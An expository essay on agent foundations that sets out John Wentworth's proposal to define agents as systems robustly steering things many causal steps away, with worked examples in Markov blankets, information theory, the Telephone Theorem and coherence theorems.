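# Defining agents by what they steer at a distance

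## Agents, boundaries and bits: the concepts needed

Agent foundations is a field of theoretical research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Loosely, an agent is something that acts to bring about certain outcomes, such as a person planning a party or a robot carrying a vase across a room. Many people in the field came to it through concern about advanced AI, and they want a definition that applies to a purely physical description of a system, one that doesn't already mark which part is the agent.

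No definition of an agent is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, a page from the wiki of the research group Dovetail, says the same of the closely related notion of an optimising system, a system that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others. John Wentworth, a researcher in the field, has proposed defining an agent as a system that steers parts of the world many causal steps away from it. His proposal draws on causal graphs, a few quantities from information theory and two earlier definitions of optimisation.

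What physical fact makes a person or a robot an agent, and a rock not one? All three consist of atoms that obey the same laws, and all three affect their surroundings. The rock diverts rain, warms up in the sun and releases the heat at night. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes, covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This definition is too broad, because the rock's surface can be viewed as a sensor for sunlight and its warmth as an action on the air.

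### Causal graphs and the line around the agent

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Take a heated room. The temperature at noon determines the reading on the thermostat, up to some error. The reading determines whether the heater runs. The heater, the weather outdoors and the temperature at noon then jointly determine how warm the room is at one o'clock. Noon and one o'clock get separate variables, so the arrows never run in a circle, and the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per variable:

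P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

The usual way to find an agent in such a graph is to draw a closed line around part of it. This line is called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. Arrows crossing into the enclosed part are observations, and arrows crossing out of it are actions. If the line encloses the thermostat's reading and the heater's switch, the thermostat observes the room's temperature and acts by turning the heater on or off.

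Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the ideal case with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, touches it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself as part of it. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, has the same form. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Real agents have no such protection. A robot is part of the world it acts on, and a falling brick can change its program. A physicist's graph of the robot and its room has no special line separating the two.

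Someone has to choose where to draw the boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting outputs to inputs in pursuit of that goal. On this account, whether a thermostat meets them depends on where the observer draws the boundary and which goal the observer assigns. For instance, the thermostat's action is a flow of heat if the boundary includes the heater, but a small electrical signal if it doesn't. If nothing constrains the choice of boundary, physics alone doesn't determine whether something is an agent. To get an answer, we would need some reason in the graph itself to prefer one boundary over another.

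### Markov blankets

Statistics offers a candidate for such a reason. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies on one side of it statistically independent of what lies on the other:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, gives the example of a closed box. Suppose it is shut on Monday and opened on Friday. Its contents interact with the rest of the world only through the walls during the week and through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened. The walls and these two states together form a blanket. If someone knew all of them in full detail, learning more about the outside world would not help them guess what the contents were doing on Wednesday. The blanket is a cut in the causal graph, which means that every path from inside to outside crosses it.

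A Markov blanket can at most mark the boundary of a thing, without showing that the thing is an agent. As *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out, a rock also has a clear boundary, and it usually lasts longer than a living creature's.

Even marking off the agent is difficult once it moves. Demski (2023), in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, reports an argument by Sam Eisenstat. In a graph of low-level physics, each variable stands for the state of some place at some time. If a fly darts left or right depending on a gust of wind, the place on the left contains the fly in some possible futures and empty air in others, and so does the place on the right. A blanket is defined for the whole probability model and is the same in all those futures, so no fixed set of places encloses the fly and nothing else. The graph could instead include a variable for "the fly, wherever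 it is", but whoever builds it that way has already located the agent and no longer needs the blanket to find it.

Wentworth replied that a blanket need not be a set of variables in the original graph. It can be any quantity that statistically separates two parts of the world, such as the temperature and light at the fly's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted the point and added a note that the argument had rested on an unnecessary assumption. But he also pointed out that quantities defined this freely no longer come with causal arrows, which makes it hard to tell inputs from outputs. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about where the agent is. Blankets are still usable after this exchange, but we can no longer hope to identify agents just by looking for cuts in a physical graph.

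Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) give a more general warning in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They argue that writers on the free energy principle, a theory of living systems associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, conflate the blanket as a tool of inference within a model with the blanket as the physical edge of an organism. A cut in a graph establishes a physical edge only if the graph is right about the world at the relevant level of detail.

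### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

In practice, boundaries leak and steering only partly succeeds, so the theory needs quantities that come in degrees. Three quantities from information theory are enough, all measured in bits.

Entropy is uncertainty. For a variable X with probabilities P(x) it is

H(X) = −∑ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely a surprise. A marble that could lie in any of 16 slots in a box, all equally likely, has 4 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find it.

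Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). If somebody looks into the box and reports only which half the marble is in, left or right, eight possible slots remain. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 3, so the mutual information between the report and the marble's position is 1 bit. If two variables are independent, their mutual information is zero.

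This gives a way to grade a boundary. With a perfect Markov blanket, inside and outside share zero bits once the blanket is known. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, uses the bits left over when the blanket is imperfect. He divides the boundary of a living system into a passive part, through which the environment acts on the system (its perceptions), and an active part, through which the system acts on the environment (its actions). "Infiltration" is information that gets from the environment to the interior or the actions without passing through the perceptions. "Exfiltration" is information that leaks outward from the interior without passing through the actions. A membrane or a skin counts as a boundary to the extent that both are small. Critch avoids the word "agent" because, in his view, many living systems with good boundaries are not very agentic.

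The third quantity, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = ∑ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

In the earlier example, the marble was equally likely to be in any of 16 slots. If someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, the marble ends up in one of the 4 slots along the lower edge, again with equal chances. The probability of each of those slots rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a factor of 4, and the base-two logarithm of 4 is 2. The divergence is therefore 2 bits, which matches the intuition that tipping the box halved the possibilities twice.

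In the theory of steering, P is the distribution with the optimiser at work, and Q is the reference distribution, the one assumed to hold without the optimiser. The number of bits of optimisation is the divergence D(P ‖ Q). The order of P and Q matters because the divergence is infinite if the optimiser produces something that has zero probability under Q. A claim about bits of optimisation is therefore only as meaningful as the assumption about what would have happened without the optimiser.

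### Two earlier definitions of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preferences. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, look at the one that occurred, and work out what share of the possibilities is at least as good. The smaller the share, the more optimisation:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities scores about 20 bits. If someone wants the marble in any slot along the lower edge, 4 of the 16 outcomes are good enough, so the score is 2 bits, the same as the KL divergence.

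The two measures can differ when a result is due to luck, because KL divergence compares whole distributions while Yudkowsky's measure scores a single result. Suppose someone strictly ranks all 16 slots by preference and nobody touches the box. By Yudkowsky's formula, the marble still scores 4 bits if it lands in the favourite slot, and about 1.2 bits on average. A reader complained similarly under Yudkowsky's post that if every nearby optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none of them was at work.

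The measure also needs the preferences as an input. If a coin is tossed thirty times, one can always invent a mind that wanted exactly the resulting string of heads and tails. Yudkowsky therefore requires that positing a mind and its wants shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the mind and its wants. For a coin that always comes up heads, "it always comes up heads" is shorter than any story about what the coin wants. Describing something as optimisation is useful when an observer can predict the narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. This is a criterion for observers, as he says, and a sufficiently powerful mind could describe even humans without referring to optimisation.

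*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by how it develops physically, without reference to preferences. Such a system tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. For example, builders who find that a wall has vanished overnight put up a new one, and a program that approaches the square root of two by repeated small corrections still reaches it after somebody overwrites its current guess. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small region, but it does not meet the definition because the starting set and the target set are the same, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint also excludes a rock on a beach, which holds together but does not move from a wide range of states into a narrow one.

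That deals with the rock, but it also lets in a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case at one end of a continuum. With the addition of a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope. The robot also differs from gravity in what Flint calls retargetability. A microscopic change to the robot's memory can make it send the ball to a different place just as reliably, and no comparable change to a valley would do this.

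Critics still find the class too wide. A review of Flint's essay objects that agency is optimisation plus learning, since an agent can steer a whole range of possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, a pandemic and runaway global warming fall under the same heading as a dangerous AI. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a similar objection to defining agency as robust goal-directedness in general. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all maintain some stable or recurrent pattern, so a concept that applies wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state cannot distinguish them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a creature under constraint may achieve nothing and still have a capacity to act that its behaviour in that setting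 would never reveal.

Neither definition settles where the optimiser ends and the optimised part begins. Yudkowsky assumes an agent with preferences and then scores the outcome. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, illustrated the gap with the example of a liver. A person who works to make money would earn nothing without a liver, so their high bank balance would be very improbable. Is the liver then an optimiser with the goal of making money? Flint thinks this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". He treats engine and object as one system, and regards the degree to which they can be separated as a further property that some systems have (a robot with a vase) and others lack (a growing tree).

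*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tries to make Flint's definition exact. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, with no boundaries given in advance. A pattern p is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the grid with p placed in it eventually reaches P. To place p in a context, the experimenter has to specify a "mask", the region of the grid that the pattern takes over. This reintroduces a boundary between agent and environment, which the experimenter chooses and which is used only at the first moment. The post leaves open how to measure the "size" of P and C.

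### Influence is not yet steering

Here, influence means any effect of a system on a variable. Steering is influence that makes a small set of outcomes of that variable much more likely than it would otherwise be. The distinction is clearest in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow fast. In Flint's example of billiard balls in motion, shifting one ball by a few inches changes where they all come to rest, but doesn't push them towards any particular arrangement. Wentworth notes that in a box of gas, collisions between molecules quickly magnify even quantum uncertainty.

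A toy calculation shows why a large effect can be useless. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step and keep only the part after the point. Then add 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly a millionth of a billionth, to the starting number. The difference doubles at each step and is exactly one half after 49 steps, so the nudge always moves the result to the other half of the interval.

Someone who knows the starting number only to twenty binary digits gains nothing from the nudge. The result is in the upper half with probability 1/2 with or without it, so the mutual information between the choice to nudge and the half in which the number ends up is zero, even though the nudge always changes the half. Someone who knows fifty digits has the same physical power over the outcome, but can work out beforehand whether a nudge is needed and land the number in the upper half every time, which is one bit of optimisation.

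KL divergence alone does not make this distinction either. Suppose that, in the reference distribution, the marble is in one slot with probability 0.985 and in each of the other fifteen with probability 0.001. A shake that makes all 16 slots equally likely produces a divergence of about 5.3 bits, more than twice the score for tipping the box, even though it does not steer the marble toward any particular slot. The divergence equals the loss of entropy, and so measures how far the possibilities have narrowed, only when the reference distribution is uniform.

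A rock has a lot of this kind of influence. It deflects the wind a little, and because the Earth's atmosphere is chaotic, that may change where it rains weeks later on the other side of the world. But nobody could name a place where the rock makes rain more likely. A person who plans a party for next month also disturbs the air, with equally untraceable results, but makes it far more likely that thirty guests will be in a particular room on a particular evening.

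## The proposal: an agent optimises something many steps away

In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) proposes basing the concept of an agent on the difference between the party planner and the rock. A system counts as an agent only if it steers something far from itself, where "far" means that many variables lie between the two. He offers this as a necessary condition, not a complete definition.

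### What goes wrong at a boundary

Wentworth starts from the usual model, a causal graph with a Cartesian boundary, in which the agent's actions push some variables towards particular values. He sees three problems with it.

Air molecules constantly hit the hairs all over a person's skin. In a detailed graph, each collision is an arrow across the boundary between the body and the world, which makes it an action or an observation by definition. Nobody thinks of the collisions that way. A person notices that the air is warm, but not that a molecule has hit a particular hair.

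People also change what they count as part of themselves, so no single physical surface always marks their boundary. Wentworth often identifies with his car while driving, and would stop identifying with a limb if he lost it.

The third problem is that the model lets any object count as an agent. Someone could draw a line around a rock, call everything that crosses the line an action or an observation, and claim that the rock optimises its own actions, whatever they are. This is the most serious of the three problems because it makes the word "agent" meaningless, while the other two only make the boundary awkward to draw.

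### Counting layers

Wentworth deals with the rock by ignoring optimisation of nearby things. Two parts of a causal graph are far apart when many layers lie between them. If somebody plans a party on the 1st and holds it on the 30th, the layers could be snapshots of the whole world at each moment in between. Each snapshot is a Markov blanket between the planning and the party. There are usually many other ways to draw the layers. Because distance is measured in layers rather than metres, a party in the planner's own kitchen is still far away if it is a month off.

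The same holds in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, its opening move affects the reward through the opponent's replies and all the later positions. The reward is therefore many steps away from that move, though people don't usually think of it as distant from the program.

A reader, aysja, doubted that all agents steer distant things. Bacteria following chemical gradients look like agents, yet the chemicals are right beside them and they get what they are after almost at once. Wentworth can't easily deny that bacteria are agents, because he uses them as an example himself. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes an *E. coli* cell swimming up the gradient around a sugar cube in a pool of water, and complains that existing models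 of the cell offer no way to recover things like goals and world models from its low-level dynamics. He replied to aysja that agents which persist over time, such as humans and bacteria, are optimising their own future state, which is far from the current decision.

The reply supports counting the bacterium as an agent, but it also supports counting the rock, whose future state is just as many layers away. Another commenter, ryan_b, remembered a story about John von Neumann, who supposedly said that atoms do excellently at evolution if its criterion is passing one's information on to the future. By that criterion, the rock is optimising for being a rock. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth allowed that one could see the rock as optimising itself, but found this uninteresting because the rock optimises nothing outside itself. He can't exclude the rock for that reason and still include a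 bacterium whose target is its own future. I think robustness to disturbance separates the two cases, which distance alone doesn't do. A cell that drifts away from the sugar swims back up the gradient, while a chipped rock stays chipped.

Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to it. Wentworth answered that such an agent would stay in its tiny corner of the universe, and that he probably wouldn't care about it. So Wentworth's condition partly reflects a choice about which systems are worth studying, and doesn't try to capture every use of the word "agent".

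### Actions as the part that arrives

Wentworth deals with the microscopic collisions by using his Telephone Theorem. Under this theorem, distant parts of the world interact only through a summary, which is the limited information that survives the layers between them. He then redefines the agent's actions as the information the summary carries from the agent towards the target, and its observations as the information the summary carries back.

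Suppose the planner types an invitation on the 1st. Weeks later, the date and address are still in thirty inboxes and calendars, but the rhythm of the typing, the warmth of the fingers and the movement of the air have left no trace that anyone could use to predict the party. The new definition therefore counts only the invitation as the action, and nobody has to decide which collisions matter.

Physical smallness is an imperfect guide to whether an interaction is small in the relevant sense, as Wentworth agreed when a commenter pointed to viruses. If the planner catches a virus on the 28th, that may well determine whether there is a party on the 30th.

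The same move also makes the boundary flexible. Suppose the planner drives to a shop for drinks. The outputs are movements of hands and feet if we draw the boundary at the skin, or the motion of the car if we draw it at the bodywork. Either way, the part that still matters on the 30th is that there are drinks in the fridge. Because the summary passes through layer after layer almost unchanged, it makes little difference which layer we choose as the boundary, though moving the boundary to a different part of the world may pick out a different agent. Wentworth even suggests that we could stop tying the boundary to one particular cut.

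He compares such an agent to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong wave that travels a long way. The agent's small actions can be spread over space and time as long as their effects add up at the target. In *Distributed Decisions*, a later post, he applies this to a group of friends who want to watch a certain film that evening. He checks Netflix while a friend looks through their parents' DVDs, and then the friend, who hasn't heard the result, checks Netflix too. A single well-organised mind wouldn't look in the same place twice, but the duplicate search may be sensible when messages are slow. The group has no shared body or memory, but it is still an agent because it steers the evening into the few states in which the friends watch the film.

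A reader called tailcalled complained that the antenna picture has no long loops in which the agent acts, the world responds and the agent acts again. Wentworth agreed that a proper model needs signals in both directions and suggested a combined transmitter and receiver.

Adam Shimi, another researcher in the field, raised the harder question of whether defining observations by the summary assumes that the agent already has the right concepts for describing the world. Suppose a storm is coming on the day of the party. The falling air pressure reaches the planner's body and carries information about the weather hours ahead, but the planner doesn't notice it. By Wentworth's definition, the pressure is still an observation. Shimi proposed changing the definition so that observations are about the content of the summary but needn't cover all of it. This seems right to me, because the physics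 determines what an agent could learn about distant things, and how much of that it does learn is a separate fact about the agent.

The definition of actions is also incomplete. In a reply under *Distributed Decisions*, a commenter who is evidently Wentworth concedes that surviving information probably has to meet further conditions before it counts as an action. None of his posts establishes the causal direction that separates actions from observations, and the agent and environment may jointly determine some parts of the summary. He also had not yet specified precisely whether a summary must survive over longer times, longer distances, or something more abstract.

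Information can survive over a distance without anything being steered. Leon Lang, who summarised several of these posts in the comments, imagined a laser that sends the text of the Bible into empty space, where it may never hit anything. He leaned towards saying that the laser is optimising something. If the laser instead sent a random string of the same length, an astronomer a light-year away could still recover every character. An enormous amount of information would arrive, but no string would be more likely to arrive than any other, so the random laser has influence without steering. The Bible laser does make one pattern of light overwhelmingly likely along its path, but if a dust cloud blocked the light, the laser would not adjust.

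### Steering as shortening a description

What does it mean to steer something into a small part of its possible states? Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, answers this with codes. A code assigns a string of bits to every possible state of the world, and an efficient code gives the short strings to the probable states, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter *e* and four signs for *q*. With the best code for a probability model M₂, describing state x takes

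L(x) = −log₂ P(x | M₂)

bits. Probabilities sum to one, so few states can have short descriptions: at most 2ᵏ states can take k bits or fewer. M₂ thus picks out a small region of the possible states, and a system that moves the world into this region makes the world cheaper to describe.

M₂ isn't anyone's belief. It plays the part of the goal. A second model, M₁(θ), gives the actual probabilities of the world's states, which depend on some adjustable setting θ, such as what the planner does today. Optimising means replacing θ with a setting θ′ that lowers the expected length of the description:

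E[−log₂ P(X | M₂) | M₁(θ′)] ≤ E[−log₂ P(X | M₂) | M₁(θ)]

The two sides are equal only if θ was already the best available setting.

This turns out to be the same thing as maximising expected utility. One direction is immediate: take u(x) = log₂ P(x | M₂) as the utility function, and shorter descriptions mean higher utility. For the other direction, start from any utility function u. Multiplying it by a positive number α or adding a constant never changes which option is best, so we can rescale it until it has the form of a log-probability:

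P(x | M₂) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = ∑ 2^(αu(x))

The description of x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits, and every unit of utility saves α bits.

Suppose there are only two outcomes: the party happens, with utility 3, or it doesn't, with utility 0. If α is 1, then Z = 2³ + 2⁰ = 9, and M₂ gives the party a probability of 8/9. Describing a world with the party takes 0.17 bits, and describing one without it takes 3.17 bits. If the planner's work raises the actual chance of the party from 0.1 to 0.9, expected utility rises by 2.4, from 0.3 to 2.7, and expected description length falls by the same amount, from 2.87 bits to 0.47.

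The expected length also splits into two parts:

expected length = H(X | M₁) + D(M₁ ‖ M₂)

(The post reverses the order of the models in the divergence, an error Lang pointed out.) In the example, the entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, because a 0.1 chance is as uncertain as a 0.9 chance. The whole gain comes from the divergence, which falls from 2.40 bits to less than a thousandth of a bit. If the entropy can't change, optimising means making the world resemble M₂, but this is not quite right if the entropy can change. For example, a planner who could make the party certain would shorten the description further, to 0.17 bits, even though certainty is a worse match for M₂'s 8/9 than a 0.9 chance is. To avoid this problem, Wentworth adds variables to X that M₂ ignores, so that the total entropy stays fixed.

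This divergence compares the world with the goal, so more steering lowers it, whereas more steering normally raises the divergence that counts bits of optimisation.

Some utility functions have no upper limit. If each additional paperclip is worth as much as the last and there is no limit on their number, the sum Z is infinite and M₂ is not a proper probability distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the comments. Wentworth's solution is to leave out Z and track only the difference in the number of bits that states take, which is enough to choose between options.

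Another commenter, localdeity, objected that goals don't always pick out a small region. Someone who dislikes a quarter of all possible states and is equally happy with the rest only needs to shrink a space of 100 bits to about 99.58. Wentworth welcomed the result, since a person like that is easy to satisfy and doesn't have to optimise much. Localdeity's other example is a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows the possibilities exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but takes more work. Wentworth replied that a full accounting would include what the energy could have achieved elsewhere in the world. For the rocks alone, though, the number of bits measures how narrow the result is and is a poor measure of the effort behind it.

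Wentworth guessed that Karl Friston had already said all this. A commenter, mattmacdermott, later confirmed it in part by showing that one term of the quantity agents minimise in Friston's theory is Wentworth's expression in different notation.

The equivalence alone doesn't exclude the rock. Neither model needs to be inside the system, so somebody could choose an M₂ that gives a short description to whatever the rock does. To have content, the definition must restrict X, the part of the world whose description gets shorter. The distance requirement is meant to do this.

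### Is a distant goal just a nearby goal?

Wentworth once thought that this requirement excluded nothing. A couple of years before the 2022 post, Shimi, whose work on the locality of goals is a precursor of the idea, suggested to him that optimisation far away might be important. Wentworth objected with dynamic programming, a method for solving problems of many steps by working backwards from the last one. If an agent maximises a utility u over something distant, X, we can calculate what each available action A is worth in terms of u:

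u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here do(A) means that we set the action to A by intervening, rather than merely learning that it was A. In the party example, sending invitations gives a 0.9 chance of the party and is worth 2.7, while doing nothing is worth 0.3. So the planner maximises a utility function over their own actions today, which is what the rock supposedly does too.

His later reply is that the conversion works in only one direction. Every distant goal yields an equivalent nearby one, but a nearby goal need not correspond to any distant one. Suppose the planner can type the invitation with either hand, and the choice of hand has no effect on the probability of the party. Then

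E[u(X) | do(left)] = E[u(X) | do(right)]

for every possible u. A utility function u′ that gives 1 to typing with the left hand and 0 to typing with the right therefore can't come from any goal about whether the party happens. If there are a thousand possible actions and two possible distant outcomes, u′ has a thousand values to choose freely and u has only two. Shimi recalled having had a similar intuition at the time, that there are more ways to optimise nearby things than one specific distant thing.

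So the objection fails, but this doesn't yet show that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't. Wentworth acknowledges this in *Optimization at a Distance* and promises a proof in an upcoming post. The next post in his sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models* argues that bits of optimisation can only be lost over a distance, but we can't tell from such a limit which systems steer at all. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth asserts without proof that a utility function over what happens in the evening would describe a rock badly.

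*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which is outside the sequence, gives the clearest proof. It uses a game with a fixed number of turns, in which the player sees the current state perfectly, each move leads to a definite next state, and only the final state has value. Suppose the player can reach any state from any other at each turn, but always stays put. From state S the player could have gone anywhere and chose S, so if the player is playing optimally, no final state can be worth more than S. The same is true of every other state, so all final states must have equal value. The player's behaviour therefore serves no distant goal except the trivial one of indifference between all final states.

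*Coherence of Caches and Agents* reaches a similar result with circular choices. A player swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie whenever it can. If only the final holding matters, the three must be equally valuable. If the individual swaps can earn rewards, however, the circle is easy to explain, because the player may simply enjoy each swap. In the discussion below the post there is a general recipe for this. Given any table V of how valuable each state x is at each time t, we can find short-term rewards r that produce it by setting

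r(t, x) = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1)

where x′ is the state that the chosen move leads to. Rewards along the way can thus justify any table at all, while a goal that concerns only the end imposes real constraints. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares this with electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but in empty space, away from the charges, only certain fields are possible.

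The theorem shows that Wentworth's condition is non-trivial in a toy world. There is good reason to expect the same in the real world, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The player who stays put could have gone elsewhere, whereas a rock could not. The theorem also needs different routes that lead to the same states. If the player always begins in one place and each final state has only one path leading to it, any behaviour is optimal for a player who values exactly the state it ends up in. The same happens if the description of each state includes a complete record of how the player got there. The proof therefore works only if we describe the distant target coarsely enough to leave out the route, and look at what the system does from more than one starting point. The theorem extends to players who are only nearly optimal, but the proof fails when part of the current state is hidden from the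 player, as it nearly always is in real life.

### Why the steering has to be robust

Looking at several starting points is a mild form of robustness, a requirement missing from the most quoted version of the condition. In a comment under the 2021 post, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a theorem about any system that steers distant parts of the world into "a relatively-small chunk of their state space". When Wentworth expanded on the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a reader named Thane pointed out the missing requirement that an interesting system succeed against powerful opposition. If the target is cut off from most of the world, for example behind the event horizon of a black hole, a few simple rules are enough to keep it in place. Thane's example of an interesting system was a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature even while a hostile human civilisation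 tries to cool it.

Thane suggested adding the word "robustly", and Wentworth did. He said that he had always meant it and was so used to the assumption that he hadn't noticed the word was missing. His earlier writing supports this. His 2021 definition requires an optimiser to improve on many different initial settings, and in the discussion of the 2022 post he named robustness to changes in the environment as a necessary condition that the post didn't address. Robustness is a matter of degree, however. An ordinary thermostat can keep a room warm on a cold night, but not with a window open in January. We therefore have to specify the range of circumstances before we can call a system's steering robust.

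Robustness also helps with a case that aysja raised alongside the bacteria. Suppose we connect a rock to a person who presses various buttons depending on the rock's internal state, so that the rock now affects distant things. Drawing the boundary around the rock, the person or both didn't seem right to aysja, since the person is clearly the optimiser but is using the rock to optimise. Wentworth answered that some boundaries are more natural than others, but that the post was only laying groundwork and wasn't meant to settle this.

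We can get somewhat further with the conditions he does give. Say the person orders pizza when the rock is warm and soup when it is cold. Information about the rock's temperature travels far, so on the summary-based definition alone it would look like an action. But if we cool the rock, soup arrives, and the rock does nothing to bring the pizza back. The person, however, will find another restaurant if the first is closed. So the rock influences what arrives, but it is the person who steers. The answer is less clear if the person wouldn't order food at all without the rock. The ordering would then depend on both, and we couldn't tell from the conditions whether to treat the rock as an organ of the agent or as a tool.

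Another commenter, Bird Concept, thought a rock isn't an optimiser for a simpler reason: a person may tidy a messy room, while a rock in the corner makes almost no difference to it. Wentworth agreed and called this the intuition behind his proposal, in which success is the test of agency.

Shimi objected to this. He argued that the hard part is judging unfamiliar systems about which we have little data, not telling a rock from a human. One such system may be bumbling about like a chimpanzee, and another may be working towards our destruction. An incompetent agent can look like a non-agent unless we already understand its mechanism. For example, a planner might write thirty careful invitations that all end up in spam folders, so nobody comes. Judged by what happened on the 30th, the planner steered no better than the rock. We could reply that the same person would succeed in most other circumstances,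 but to know that, we would have to observe them in those circumstances or look at how they make their plans.

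## Which information survives over a distance

Wentworth's definitions of actions and observations rely on the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a sentence down a line and what reaches the last player barely resembles the original. In the theorem, nested layers of the world, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, take the place of the players. In the party-planning example, M₀ might be the world when the planner sends the invitations.

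According to the theorem, the amount of information about M₀ that each layer loses must shrink towards zero. This happens either because hardly any information is left or because the layers pass on what is left almost perfectly. Information that gets through a layer with no loss must take the form of a quantity that has exactly the same value in that layer and the next.

### The proof

Each layer is a Markov blanket, so anyone who knows Mₙ in full learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁. In symbols, I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = 0. The information that two neighbouring layers together hold about M₀ is the same whichever of them we look at first:

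I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

The left side is the loss between the two layers. It can't be negative, because mutual information never is, so the information about M₀ never rises from one layer to the next. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result. Since the information can't fall below zero either, it approaches a limit (provided it was finite to start with), and the losses shrink towards zero.

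Now suppose that one step loses nothing. Then neither of the two layers adds anything to the other for predicting M₀, so both give the same probabilities for it:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

Let fₙ be the function that takes a state of Mₙ and returns the complete set of probabilities for M₀. The equation becomes

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. It contains all the layer's information about M₀, because two states with the same value of fₙ lead to the same predictions. Conversely, if a quantity always has the same value in two layers, and each layer gives information about M₀ only through that quantity, the step between them loses no information about M₀.

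*The Telephone Theorem* proves this for a step that loses no information, but real losses may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work on these questions, covers this case by proving that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to a limit. This means that the probability of fₙ(Mₙ) differing from the limit by more than any fixed amount approaches zero as n grows.

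In the theorem, the function fₙ is only a set of probabilities for M₀, though in the best-known examples it amounts to something familiar, such as a temperature. A commenter under the original post gave a summary they called uncharitable, which was that these probabilities are all anyone needs from Mₙ to predict M₀, and that in the long run they stop changing much from one layer to the next. The first claim is true by definition, and the second means that information already lost can't be lost again. The summary is a fair account of the mathematics. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the conserved quantities in a given system.

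### What fades and what lasts

Suppose M₀ is the result of a fair coin toss, and each layer copies the previous one with a 0.1 probability of error. Two errors cancel out, so after n layers the copy is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. The first copy holds 0.531 bits of information about the toss. The tenth is wrong 44.6% of the time and holds about 0.008 bits. The information approaches zero as n grows, because only a constant is certain to keep the same value from one layer to the next.

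Wentworth's physical example is measuring a hot toaster's temperature from across the room, with successive shells of air as the layers. The air gets cooler with distance, but if the cooling is predictable, no information is lost, because anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it. Draughts do destroy information because their effects can't be predicted.

In a sealed box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. The energy, the volume and the number of molecules are the same in every snapshot, so they survive. Wentworth thinks the positions and velocities of individual molecules don't survive, because collisions magnify quantum uncertainty.

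The loss of information depends on quantum uncertainty. If the molecules obeyed Newton's laws exactly, we could run the laws backwards from Friday's snapshot and recover Monday's in every detail, so the conserved quantity would be the complete state of the gas. Chaos would make this recovery hopeless for anyone who measures with limited precision, but the layers would still contain the information.

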